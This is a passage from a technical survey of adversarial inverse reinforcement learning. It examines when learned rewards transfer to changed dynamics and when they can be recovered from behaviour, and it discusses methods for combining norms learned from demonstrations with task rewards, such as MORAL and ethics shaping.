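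They then ran two tests with continuous movement. In each, they learned a reward in a training environment, changed the environment, and trained a new policy on the fixed reward. The first was a small maze in which a point had to reach a goal. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test, so repeating the old path led into the wall. The second used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which learned to run in a set direction. For the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The original ant ran sideways, but the disabled one had to turn to face its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs.

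The scores are true rewards averaged over five runs, and higher is better. GAIL returns no reusable reward, so its row shows the score of its trained policy when moved directly to the new environment.

| Method | Reward depends on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
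| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL performed almost as well as training on the true reward. AIRL with a state-action reward did slightly worse than transferring GAIL's policy unchanged, as one would expect if that reward mostly encodes the expert's moves. GAN-GCL failed with both kinds of reward, but it also learned poorly in the original environments, so its scores provide little evidence about the value of restricting the reward to states.

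State-only AIRL was the only method whose reward made the disabled ant move forwards, but its score of 130.3 was only 41% of what training on the true reward achieved. "Robust to changes in dynamics" is therefore a fair description of the maze result but somewhat overstates the ant result.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests with their own code in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the maze, state-only AIRL scored −8.07, while an expert trained on the true reward scored −4.98. On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL scored 175.5, which is 41% of the expert's 432.7 and the same proportion as in 2017. With a state-action reward, AIRL scored −19.28 in the maze and 46.1 on the ant. The absolute scores differ from those of 2017, but the ranking is the same.

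Other changes to the ant give less consistent results, so a reward that survives one change of body may not survive another. *oIRL* (2020) trained an ant to crawl sideways and used AIRL as a baseline. AIRL scored 134.3 when one leg was shorter in the test, but −11.6 when all the legs were twice as long.

The algorithm that trains the policy may also affect how well the reward transfers. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learned its rewards with PPO and used SAC only to train a policy on them in the new environment, because the reward that AIRL learned with SAC was not fully disentangled. SAC needs fewer simulation steps, but a reward learned with it may transfer less well.

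### Why the ant falls short

The gap most likely exists because the ant's true reward depends on actions as well as the state. Qureshi and colleagues point out that rewards for walking robots usually include a penalty for large forces, which are actions. A state-only reward can't represent this penalty. Their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

Results from other methods support this explanation. Ni and colleagues ran the same test on two other IRL methods with state-only rewards, which scored 141.1 and 145.5. That is only slightly better than AIRL, so the ceiling seems to come from the restriction and not from adversarial training. (Anyone comparing the tables should note that theirs gives GAIL −29.9 on the ant, which is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze.)

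Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance even when the environment stays the same. In Qureshi and colleagues' imitation tests, with 20 demonstrations per task, state-only AIRL scored 121 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,826 for AIRL with a state-action reward and 2,140 for the expert. Fu and colleagues found a much smaller drop on the same robot with 50 demonstrations.

Qureshi and colleagues' own method keeps the action in the reward and restricts the potential instead. It ties the potential to "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions influence which state comes next. Its reward scored 348.4 on the disabled ant, or 81% of the expert's score, and −7.01 in the maze. These results are consistent with the second theorem, because a reward of this kind must fail under some dynamics, but not necessarily these. However, the method has no guarantee comparable to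 the first theorem, and its inventors made the comparison themselves.

Outside robotics, true rewards that depend only on the state may be uncommon. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely meet this condition, because people's payoffs depend on their actions.

### Which norms fit a state-only reward

None of these experiments involved a norm, so what follows is an inference from the theory and the ant.

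Norms about where an agent may be are the easiest to express. "Keep out of the garden" can be written as a penalty on one tile, and the penalty still applies when somebody moves a wall or changes what an action does. The same is true of any norm about a condition that the state describes. A state-only reward can penalise driving too fast if the state includes speed, or standing between two people who are talking if it includes people's positions.

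Norms about how to do something are harder to express in a state-only reward. "Close the gate gently" concerns the force of a push, much as the ant's penalty does, so a robot with a state-only reward could stay out of every private area and still slam every gate. The designer can fix this by adding a relevant quantity to the state, such as the gate's speed as it closes. The penalty then arrives one step after the push, so with γ = 0.9 it must be about 11% larger to have the same effect.

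Because g depends only on the current state, it can enforce a norm about earlier events only if the state records them. For example, if the norm is "ring the bell before you pass the gate" and the state contains only the agent's position, g has a single value at the gate and must penalise everyone who passes or no one. If the state also records whether the agent has rung the bell, g can penalise being at the gate without having rung it. Both the demonstrations and the simulator must include this record.

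Adding the agent's last action to the state and letting training work out what matters brings the original problem back. In the three-state example, the training data would then contain visits to A only after action a and visits to B only after action b. A reward for being in A and a reward for having just taken action a would fit these data equally well. After the swap, the agent arrives in A after b and in B after a. Neither combination occurred in training, so g is arbitrary for both. Adding a specific fact, such as whether the bell has rung, is safer because the fact keeps its meaning when the dynamics change. But, as with Guo and colleagues' context variables, the designer then has to know roughly what the norm is about.

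The transfer experiments also tested only whether the reward could carry over something the expert pursued, which was a goal in the maze and forward movement for the ant. Every demonstration showed that behaviour. Most norms also prohibit something, so the reward must carry over a penalty on states the expert avoided, and the experiments did not test this. The theorem assumes that the learned score is right for every possible transition, including those into the garden, which compliant neighbours never make. A state-only reward keeps a penalty when the dynamics change, but only if training produced the penalty.

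## When the true reward can be recovered

A learned reward that passes one transfer test may still differ from the expert's. Whether AIRL can recover the expert's reward depends on how AIRL works and on how much anyone could infer from behaviour using any method.

### What behaviour reveals

The econometricians Magnac and Thesmar proved the basic result in 2002 for models of people making repeated choices, and Cao and colleagues proved it for soft-optimal agents. Two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment if and only if

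r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ of the state. Behaviour therefore fixes the reward only up to a potential, which is one free number per state. More recordings from the same environment don't help.

Even a perfectly known policy contains too few independent numbers to determine the reward. The reward consists of 36 numbers, one for each of the four actions on each of the nine tiles. The action probabilities on each tile add up to one, so the policy provides only three independent numbers per tile, or 27 in all. The nine missing numbers correspond to the values of the nine tiles.

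Even this result assumes that the observer knows the discount factor γ and how strongly the expert values randomness (the weight on entropy). In the three-state example, suppose A is a public path, B is a private garden, and the expert goes to A 86% of the time. The reward at A must then be 2 higher than at B if γ is 0.9, but 3.6 higher if γ is 0.5. Doubling the weight on entropy doubles both differences. The result also requires the expert to take every action with positive probability, so it doesn't cover an expert who never trespasses in the garden.

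Assuming that the reward depends only on the state removes most of the ambiguity. Kang shows that an observer can then determine the reward up to a constant, unless there is a non-constant function of the state, Φ, for which Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] does not depend on the action. Whether such a function exists depends only on the dynamics, so a designer can check for one before recording demonstrations.

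According to Kang, AIRL recovers the true reward when that reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

### When the true reward depends on the action

Suppose the expert doesn't mind entering the garden but dislikes action b, perhaps because it means pushing a heavy gate. If b reduces the expert's reward by 1 wherever it leads, the expert chooses a 73% of the time. A state-only reward can't represent a penalty on an action, so training assigns the penalty to the destination and makes the reward at B 1.11 lower than at A. If someone then swaps the two actions, the expert will still choose a 73% of the time and end up in the garden. An agent trained on the learned reward will mostly choose b and stay out, because that reward contains a norm the expert never followed.

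Larger environments offer a way to detect this. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy only if a single set of state values v satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ ( E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b] )

for every state and every pair of actions. In the garden grid, people can step to the top left corner or into the garden from two places, the start tile and the middle of the top row. If the reward depends only on the tile, the odds between these two moves must be the same in both places. If the odds differ by more than sampling error, no state-only reward fits. If they agree, the true reward may still depend on the action, as in the example of the heavy gate, where only one state offers a choice.

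### When the dynamics are random

AIRL's score, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), depends only on the current state and the next state, but it has to match the soft advantage, which also depends on the action the agent chose. Gleave and Toyer point out that when two different actions can lead to the same next state, there may be no function of the two states that equals the soft advantage.

Suppose that in the three-state example each action leads to the wrong place one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, an expert who chooses action a 80% of the time then has a penalty of 1.93 on B. The correct score is −0.22 for choosing a and −1.61 for choosing b, but AIRL has to give every arrival at B the same score, whether the expert slipped or meant to go there. Because of this, AIRL underestimates the strength of the norm. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the two updates balance when the learner chooses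 a only 73% of the time and the penalty is 1.38.

Kang describes a 2024 fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average over the next states that a learned model predicts. This lets the score match the soft advantage, but the reward may still be ambiguous. Suppose action a always leads to A, while b leads to B or C with equal probability. Raising the reward at B by 1 and lowering it at C by 1 leaves the expected reward of b unchanged, so the agent's choices stay the same. If B is a private garden and C is a public playground, behaviour shows how bad they are on average but not which one people want to avoid.

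To rule this out, Cao and colleagues require each state to have at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Here there are two actions and three next states, so the requirement isn't met.

### When training stops early

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic again and the expert goes to A 86% of the time, so that the true gap between A and B is 2. Training stops when the learner goes to A only 60% of the time, although the discriminator is already perfect for that learner. The expert still visits A more often and B less often than the learner does, and f contains this difference as well as the expert's preference. The gap in the learned reward is therefore 3.4, and a new agent trained on it would go to A more than 95% of the time.

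This error would disappear if the learner matched the expert's visit frequencies, but training may never get that far. A practical check is to compare how often the expert and the learner visit each state, and to compare rewards saved at several late points in training. If the penalty on the garden is still changing, it is too early to interpret its size.

### When states are not connected

Fu and colleagues' three-state example does not meet their condition that the dynamics be decomposable, which requires every state to be linked to every other. A and B are linked because S can lead to either, but A and B lead only to S, so nothing links S to them. The true rewards are 0 at S, +1 at A and −1 at B. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1.8, −1 and −3 produce exactly the same behaviour, because from S a trip to A is still worth 0.9 and a trip to B is still worth −0.9. The reward at A is 2 higher than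 at B in both cases, so the agent still prefers A. But if a new environment lets the agent stand still, it will stay at A under the true reward and at S under the alternative.

Kang adds that every state must be reachable from some state. If the agent can never return to the start tile, the reward learned for that tile is arbitrary. This matters only if the reward is used in an environment where the agent can return.

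Cao and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, an observer who knows the policy can determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if decomposability holds. In stochastic environments, decomposability isn't enough. Their counterexample is an agent with only one action, after which any state may follow. All the states are linked, so decomposability holds, but the agent has no choices, so its policy gives no information about its reward.

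In a finite, deterministic simulator, the check forms a group for each state, containing all the states that its actions can lead to, and then merges any groups that overlap. The environment passes if one group remains and contains every state.

### The rank condition

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* responds to critics who call decomposability too idealised, and replaces it with

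rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it has.

The argument starts from two state-only rewards with the same optimal policy. Their difference b(s) equals γE[u(s′)|s,a] − u(s) for some potential u and every action a. Averaging over the expert's actions gives the matrix equation (γP − I)u = b. The paper then argues that if the rank condition holds and γ approaches 1, u must be constant, which makes b constant too.

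The rank condition holds when the expert always ends up in the same set of states, wherever it starts, and fails when there are two or more separate sets of states that the expert can't leave. The paper gives an example with three states, in which the middle state leads to the left end, to itself or to the right end with equal probability, and each end leads only to itself. This environment is decomposable, but the rank is 1 instead of 2, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward there.

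Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that this conclusion is wrong if the three exits are separate actions. An expert who takes each exit equally often must value all three states equally. The two ends therefore have the same reward, and the reward in the middle is log 3 (about 1.10) lower to offset the entropy bonus the agent earns there.

The rank condition can also wrongly indicate that the reward is recoverable, which could do more damage than wrongly ruling recovery out. Gleave and Toyer describe an environment with two states, where the agent can only alternate between them. This environment satisfies the condition, but the agent never has a choice, so any pair of rewards for the two states fits its behaviour.

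| Environment | Decomposable? | Rank condition? | State-only reward recoverable from the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, back and forth | No | Yes | No |
| S, A and B | No | Yes | No |
| S, A and B, with an option to stay at S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Middle state with three separate exits | Yes | No | Yes |
| One action, any state may follow | Yes | Yes | No |

The derivation fails for two reasons. First, it averages over actions, which discards the comparisons between actions in the same state that are needed to identify the reward. Second, its last step solves the matrix equation with zero on the right-hand side instead of b. For a deterministic environment, the condition to check is decomposability.

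### Large state spaces

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that checking the rank condition is unnecessary because it almost always holds when there are many states. Since P is usually unknown, they treat it as random. To generate each row, they draw a positive random number for every state and divide each number by their total. This assumes that all sets of transition probabilities are equally plausible.

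In a large matrix of this kind, every entry is close to 1/|S|. The random deviations largely cancel, so P − I behaves almost like −I with one direction removed. Singular values describe how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions, and the rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The paper proves that one singular value of P − I is zero and that the others are very likely to be within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed with this. The result also held in a simulated maze with barriers, made by setting some probabilities to zero, but wider barriers moved the singular values further from 1.

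The assumption about P is the weak point, because it lets the agent jump from any tile to almost any other in a single step, whereas on a real map each tile has only a few neighbours. A 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around, with an agent that moves at random in four directions, has 900 states, like the smaller simulation, but its smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.011, far below 1. The grid passes the rank test but, like the garden grid without a "stay" action, it isn't decomposable, so the reward has the ambiguity that the test was meant to exclude.

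Even in the random world, the reward would be hard to recover in practice. If each action has its own randomly drawn transition matrix, all the actions lead to nearly the same distribution of next states, and the differences between them shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√|S|. The expert's choices would then contain very little information about how the states compare, so the argument doesn't justify skipping the check.

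### Which policy optimiser to use

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL is the likely cause when transfer fails. The experimental evidence for this is better than the theory. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has two of the same authors, tested every combination of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and for training a new policy on it. The tests covered five transfers, three between mazes and two between ant bodies, with five runs each.

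Learning the reward with PPO and then training a new policy on it with SAC worked nearly as well as training SAC on the true reward in all five environments. Using PPO for both stages also did well in the simplest maze. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. For imitation in an unchanged environment, however, SAC did better than PPO, learning faster and nearly matching the expert. Results with TD3, whose policies are deterministic, varied widely between runs.

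Neither paper explains the difference convincingly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives an extra term in the reward that SAC learns, proportional to the average log-probability of the expert's next action. But the derivation assumes an expert who maximises reward without an entropy bonus. Such an expert normally takes one best action with probability 1, whose log is zero, so the extra term disappears. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to variance from reweighting old samples, but standard SAC doesn't reweight them. A simpler possibility is that SAC adds its own entropy bonus to a reward that already includes one.

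These experiments also may not have transferred the reward term g, because the algorithm as printed re-optimises the discriminator's full log-odds, f − log π. After perfect training the log-odds are zero everywhere, so good transfer is not clear evidence that AIRL recovered the true reward. Learning with PPO and re-optimising with SAC is still a sensible default, but the evidence for it comes from one group's experiments with mazes and ants.

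### Fixing the reward of one action

If an environment fails these checks, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Econometricians usually assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

Suppose the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state. The soft-optimality equations then give

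V(s) = γ E[V(s′)|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

V is the only term in the equation that can't be observed, and Kang shows that the equation has exactly one solution. Once V is known, log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] gives the reward of every other action. This works even when the true reward depends on the action and the dynamics are random.

The calculation is easiest when the anchor action ends the episode. Suppose people in the garden grid can go home at any point, for a reward of zero. The value of a tile is then −log π(home|s). If 10% of people on the start tile go home, its value is 2.30, and if 5% of those in the top left corner do, the corner's value is 3.00. If 60% of people on the start tile go up to the corner, the reward for that step is log 0.6 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 3.00, or about −0.9.

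Kang notes that AIRL can supply log π for this calculation when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, estimating the policy directly from the recordings is better.

He calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because any choice of anchor reward can fit the observed behaviour. But a wrong anchor shifts the learned reward by a potential, which can change the best policy when the reward is transferred to new dynamics. This mistake can't be detected from the recordings. Norms make a good anchor harder to find. For example, standing still in the garden is itself a violation, so an anchor that makes standing still worth zero everywhere rules out part of the penalty that the project set out to learn.

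### Several environments, several experts, or a deadline

Recordings from a second environment can also resolve the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that if two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on the action.

Swapping the two actions in the three-state example creates a second environment that separates a penalty attached to an action from one attached to a place. An expert who disliked the gate will still choose a after the swap, while one who disliked the garden will switch to b. The swap doesn't reveal how S compares with A and B, because the agent still has to alternate between them. Adding an expert with a different discount factor doesn't reveal this either, but giving the agent an option to stand still would.

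How accurately the reward can be recovered also depends on how different the two settings are. Finding the reward means solving a system of linear equations, and if the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the system is to such errors by comparing its largest singular value with its second smallest.

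A deadline provides similar information within one environment. On the last step the expert has no future to plan for, so its choices show how the immediate rewards of the actions compare, provided the observer knows what each final position is worth. The way choices change when more time remains shows how the states compare. Cao and colleagues prove that a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough in a deterministic environment where the agent can stay on the start tile and reach every other tile within d moves. That would be four steps in the garden grid. The observer needs the expert's action probabilities at each time step, which requires many short recordings, and an AIRL implementation would have to include the time remaining in the state.

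All these comparisons assume that the reward stays the same. That is plausible when designers change a robot's legs, but less so for a norm. A community may mind trespassing less when the detour is long, and two neighbours may not care equally about the same garden. A difference in behaviour could then come from a difference in the norm, but the calculation would attribute it to the dynamics.

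## Combining learned norms with a task and with each other

A reward learned from people who respect a norm is rarely enough to guide an agent. The agent also has a task to perform, and the people who demonstrated the norm may disagree, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each reward. In the simplest case, there is one norm and one task, and the designer already knows the task's reward.

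### One norm and one task

Peschl combines the two inside AIRL's training loop. The discriminator trains as usual, but the policy now maximises the expected total of

λ ( f(s,a) − log π(a|s) ) + (1 − λ) r₀(s,a),

where r₀ is the task reward and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 this is ordinary AIRL, and with λ = 0 it is ordinary reinforcement learning on the task.

The first term keeps the agent close to the demonstrators. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the maximum entropy model gives p(τ) = exp(f(τ))/Z, so the total of f − log π along a trajectory τ is log p(τ) − log π(τ), plus a constant. Averaged over the agent's own trajectories, this is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and p, a measure of how much the two differ that is zero only when they are identical. The agent therefore pursues the task but pays a price for behaving unlike the demonstrators.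 Its best policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

p(τ) exp( r₀(τ) (1 − λ)/λ ).

Suppose one neighbour in ten crosses the garden, and the task reward is −1 per step, so that crossing saves two steps. The agent crosses 15% of the time with λ = 0.8, 45% with λ = 0.5, and almost always with λ = 0.2. If the neighbours never cross, and the learned score gives crossing a probability of one in a million, the agent crosses 0.3% of the time with λ = 0.2 but 98.5% with λ = 0.1, so a small change in λ can determine whether the agent follows the norm.

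The suitable value of λ also depends on the scale of the task reward. Setting λ to 0.1 gives the task reward nine times the weight of f. If the task reward is then multiplied by ten, λ has to rise to about 0.53 to produce the same behaviour, so a value from one project is of little use in another.

The garden example also counts the task twice. The neighbours are walking somewhere too, so f already includes their dislike of extra steps. With one neighbour in ten crossing, f is −1 per step and about −3.5 for the garden, so an agent that simply maximises f stays on the path. Adding r₀ with equal weight doubles the penalty for the path's two extra steps from 2 to 4, which makes the agent cross the garden.

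Peschl's experiment avoids this because the demonstrators ignored the task. In a simulated burning warehouse, the agent's task was to spend as much time as possible on one tile, which might stand for calling the fire brigade. The agent could also save lost workers, who wandered around the building, by moving onto their positions within the 100-step episode. The ten human demonstrations showed someone heading mostly for the workers. Peschl trained one agent for each value of λ, with a million steps each. With λ = 0.1, the agent saved workers and still spent time on the tile.

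The low value may reflect how the demonstrations were made. Since the demonstrators neglected the tile, the discriminator would treat time spent there as a sign that the behaviour came from the learner, and f would penalise it. The task reward would then need a large weight to overcome that penalty. Peschl calls the results preliminary. They concern an obligation to help, and a prohibition would be a harder test.

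### Ethics shaping

Recordings of people pursuing many different goals offer another way to separate norms from tasks. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. Joggers may not mind the mud on the bottom row, and dog walkers may have no reason to go to the goal tile, but all of them keep out of the garden. Such recordings are also cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations of one task.

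The method estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state, and adjusts the task reward in only two cases. The learner receives a penalty when it favours an action more than people do and people almost never take it. It receives a bonus when it favours an action less than people do and people usually take it. The adjustment is proportional to the KL divergence between the learner's action probabilities and people's in that state.

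Unlike reward shaping in the usual sense, this method is meant to change the best policy. The adjustment disappears when the learner acts as people do and, like GAIL's discriminator, leaves no fixed reward for the norm.

Wu and Lin tested the method on three simulated tasks, using synthetic data instead of human recordings. In the first, a robot crossed a 10 by 10 room to fetch milk. The room contained 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot comforted a crying baby by moving onto its square, but hurt any other baby whose square it moved onto. The simulated people followed the rules 95% of the time and moved at random the rest of the time. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more of them than the simulated people did, because it could plan a route past several crying babies while they reacted only to those next to them. In the second, a driving task, the method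 greatly reduced the number of injured cats the car hit, without noticeably more collisions. In the third, the car had to pick up confused elderly people from the road. With the method, it rescued many more of them but scored slightly lower on the driving task.

A few recordings can greatly change the estimate of what people do. With two possible actions and the confidence level of 0.95 that Wu and Lin use, one recording of someone going up reduces the estimated probability of going right to 5%. Three such recordings reduce it to about one in 6,900. A few walkers who happened to prefer the top row could therefore produce a false prohibition, so the method relies on having many varied recordings.

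### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, train two separate policies, one on the task reward and the other on a reward learned through IRL from compliant demonstrations. An orchestrator then chooses which policy controls the agent at each step. The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option gives the most reward in which circumstances. Its own reward is a weighted sum of the two rewards and the future value of the next state under each, with weight λ on the norm.

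They tested this on the video game Pac-Man, where the norm was not to eat ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for each one. The 100 demonstrations came from a program that avoided ghosts but took a random action 3% of the time. The task policy averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The norm policy averaged 1,269 points, out of a maximum of about 1,370 for a player who avoids ghosts, and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

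For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the norm policy whenever a ghost was edible and the task policy otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues say they combined policies rather than rewards mainly because an observer can then see which policy is in control. But they gave the orchestrator the distance to the nearest edible ghost as an input, so it didn't have to discover when the norm mattered.

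As in the garden example, the agent's behavior changed abruptly with λ. It ate many ghosts at λ = 0.215 and almost none at 0.22. For a strict prohibition, a designer can choose a value well above this threshold, but a norm that the task should sometimes override can be tuned only within a very narrow range of λ.

Switching between policies can also miss the best compromise between norm and task. If the norm policy always takes the bottom row and the task policy always crosses the garden, the agent will never go up from the start tile, even if the top row is the best route. A single policy trained on a combined reward can find that route, but then nobody can tell which reward was responsible for a given step.

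Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a more basic objection. The reward behind the norm policy also values eating dots and winning, so they argue that there is no separate moral standard for judging any of the agent's behaviour right or wrong. The learned reward supports their argument, since it makes eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, while in the reward that produced the demonstrations eating one was at most twice as bad. A score that AIRL learns from people's everyday behaviour mixes norm and task in the same way.

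Knoks and Slavkovik prefer methods that keep a separate reward for each value. They discuss work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose agents maximise the most important value first and use the others only to choose among the policies that remain. This gives norms a clear priority, but the ranking is the same in every situation. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a promise to meet a friend gives way when a child is drowning, but in other situations keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

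### Several experts who disagree

Peschl's 2021 method assumes that the demonstrated norms are consistent. But if litter blew into the private garden, some neighbours might still keep out while others stepped in to pick it up, and a single reward learned from both groups would not describe either one.

In *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learn a separate reward for each expert and then ask someone how to weigh the rewards.

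1. Run AIRL separately on each expert's demonstrations. This gives one score fᵢ and one imitation policy per expert.
2. Divide each score by the absolute value of the average total that its own imitation policy earns, so that the scores have comparable sizes.
3. Add the task reward as a further component, if there is one.
4. Start with a probability distribution over the weights. Peschl and colleagues treat all non-negative weight vectors of length at most one as equally likely.
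5. Train a policy with PPO on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average weights under the current distribution.
6. Show someone two of the policy's recent trajectories and ask which is better.
7. Update the distribution with the answer, and return to step 5 until the questions run out.

For fixed weights that sum to one, they prove that the best entropy-regularised policy minimises the weighted average of its KL divergences from the experts' trajectory distributions. In a deterministic environment, this policy multiplies the experts' trajectory probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose the first group of neighbours enters the garden once in 10,000 walks and the second group enters 90% of the time. With equal weights, the agent enters 3% of the time, although the two groups average 45%. The agent rarely does anything that one expert almost never does,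 so the method favours prohibitions over permissions. This calculation ignores the normalisation in step 2, which changes each expert's influence.

That normalisation may have the unwanted effect of magnifying the scores of more consistent experts. Since f ends up as the log-probability of the expert's action, its average at a single choice is −0.50 for an expert who goes up 80% of the time and down otherwise, and −0.06 for one who goes up 99% of the time. Dividing by these numbers magnifies the second expert's score about nine times as much. The starting point is therefore less neutral than it looks, though the questions can correct for this by lowering that expert's weight.

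According to its appendix, MORAL uses Fu and colleagues' split discriminator but passes the whole score f to the second stage, not just the state-only reward g. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the rewards. In an unchanged environment, it should make little difference to the best policy. It can affect the comparisons, however, because the potential of the last state remains in the total for an episode of fixed length. Two otherwise equal walks may then score differently only because they end in different places.

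### Updating the weights by hand

MORAL assumes that the person answering is more likely to choose the trajectory with the higher weighted total, but sometimes errs. For trajectories A and B with reward totals r(A) and r(B), and weights w, the probability of choosing A is

exp(w·r(A)) / ( exp(w·r(A)) + exp(w·r(B)) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Let the first reward be for privacy and the second for tidiness. Walk A goes round the garden and scores +1 for privacy and −1 for tidiness. Walk B goes into the garden to collect the litter and scores −1 for privacy and +1 for tidiness. For simplicity, suppose only three pairs of weights are possible, each with an initial probability of one third.

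| Weights (privacy, tidiness) | Probability of choosing A | New probability if the answer is A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The last column is each starting probability times the probability of the answer, divided by the sum of these products. The average weight on privacy rises from 0.50 to 0.61, and PPO continues with that weight. A second such answer would raise it to 0.68. To make the computation easier, Peschl and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry probability with the smaller of 1 and exp(w·(r(A) − r(B))). With this substitution, the first answer raises the weight to 0.59.

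The example also shows why the scores should be similar in size. If the privacy score were fifty times larger, a single answer in favour of B, even a careless one, would put almost all the probability on the lowest privacy weight.

MORAL chooses its questions so that either answer would rule out as many weights as possible. For each candidate pair, it calculates the probability that the person would choose A and the probability that they would choose B, each averaged over the current distribution of weights. It then asks about the pair whose smaller probability is largest. In the example both probabilities are 0.5, the highest value the smaller one can have. If A were better by 2 on both rewards, the person would choose A with 88% probability under all three pairs of weights. The smaller probability would be 0.12, and the answer would teach the agent nothing about the weights because it would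 be equally likely under each pair.

But two identical walks also score 0.5, because each is equally likely to be chosen, and a question about them is useless. The substitute formula gives identical walks a score of zero, so it is better to use it for choosing questions as well as for updating the weights.

### The Emergency test

Peschl and colleagues first tested MORAL with one norm and one task. The environment, Emergency, is a 6 by 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps and earns a task reward of 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher. From 50 demonstrations by an agent that the researchers had trained to save as many people as possible, AIRL learned the norm of helping people. A program then answered 25 questions by choosing the trajectory that saved more people or, in a tie, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

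The MORAL paper compares MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. That earlier method trains a single reward network on comparisons, without demonstrations.

| | People saved, of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher, of 75 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 (± 0.13) | 40.08 (± 2.9) | 25 |
| Preferences alone | 5.62 (± 0.17) | 12.32 (± 3.0) | 1,000 |

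The two methods saved almost the same number of people, but MORAL spent more than three times as long fighting the fire. It had already reached a reasonable compromise after ten questions, when it saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher.

MORAL's advantage at the extinguisher is not very surprising, because it received the task reward directly. The other method had to learn that the extinguisher mattered from the questions where both trajectories saved the same number of people. Peschl and colleagues gave it 1,000 questions to make up for the missing reward and demonstrations. The experiment shows that a known task reward and demonstrations greatly reduce the number of questions needed, but not that AIRL is a better way to learn the norm than comparisons are.

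### The Delivery test

The second test used two conflicting experts in Delivery, a 16 by 16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. With only 50 steps, the agent can't do everything. One expert demonstrated helping people and the other demonstrated cleaning, and both avoided the vases. The task reward was 1 for each delivery.

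The program that answered the questions had a fixed target proportion of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 3:1:1, and chose whichever trajectory came closer to it. Peschl and colleagues ran MORAL with every proportion that the numbers 1 to 3 can form, using 25 questions and 8 million steps each time. Most of the resulting policies came very close to the target proportion. Most were also Pareto-optimal among those found, meaning no other policy found did better on one aim without doing worse on another.

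Closeness to a proportion is an odd standard because it ignores how much the agent gets done. With a target of 3:1:1, an agent that makes three deliveries, helps one person and cleans one tile scores perfectly and beats one that makes nine deliveries, helps three people and cleans four tiles. But no weighted sum of rewards can represent such a preference exactly, so MORAL did well even though its model of the preference was wrong.

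Avoiding the vases is the closest thing to a prohibition in these experiments. No question mentioned them, yet some policies avoided them and still made enough deliveries. The agent broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose, because vases do not affect the delivery reward. An agent can therefore learn an unstated norm from demonstrations, but it follows the norm only while the learned rewards have enough weight relative to the task reward.

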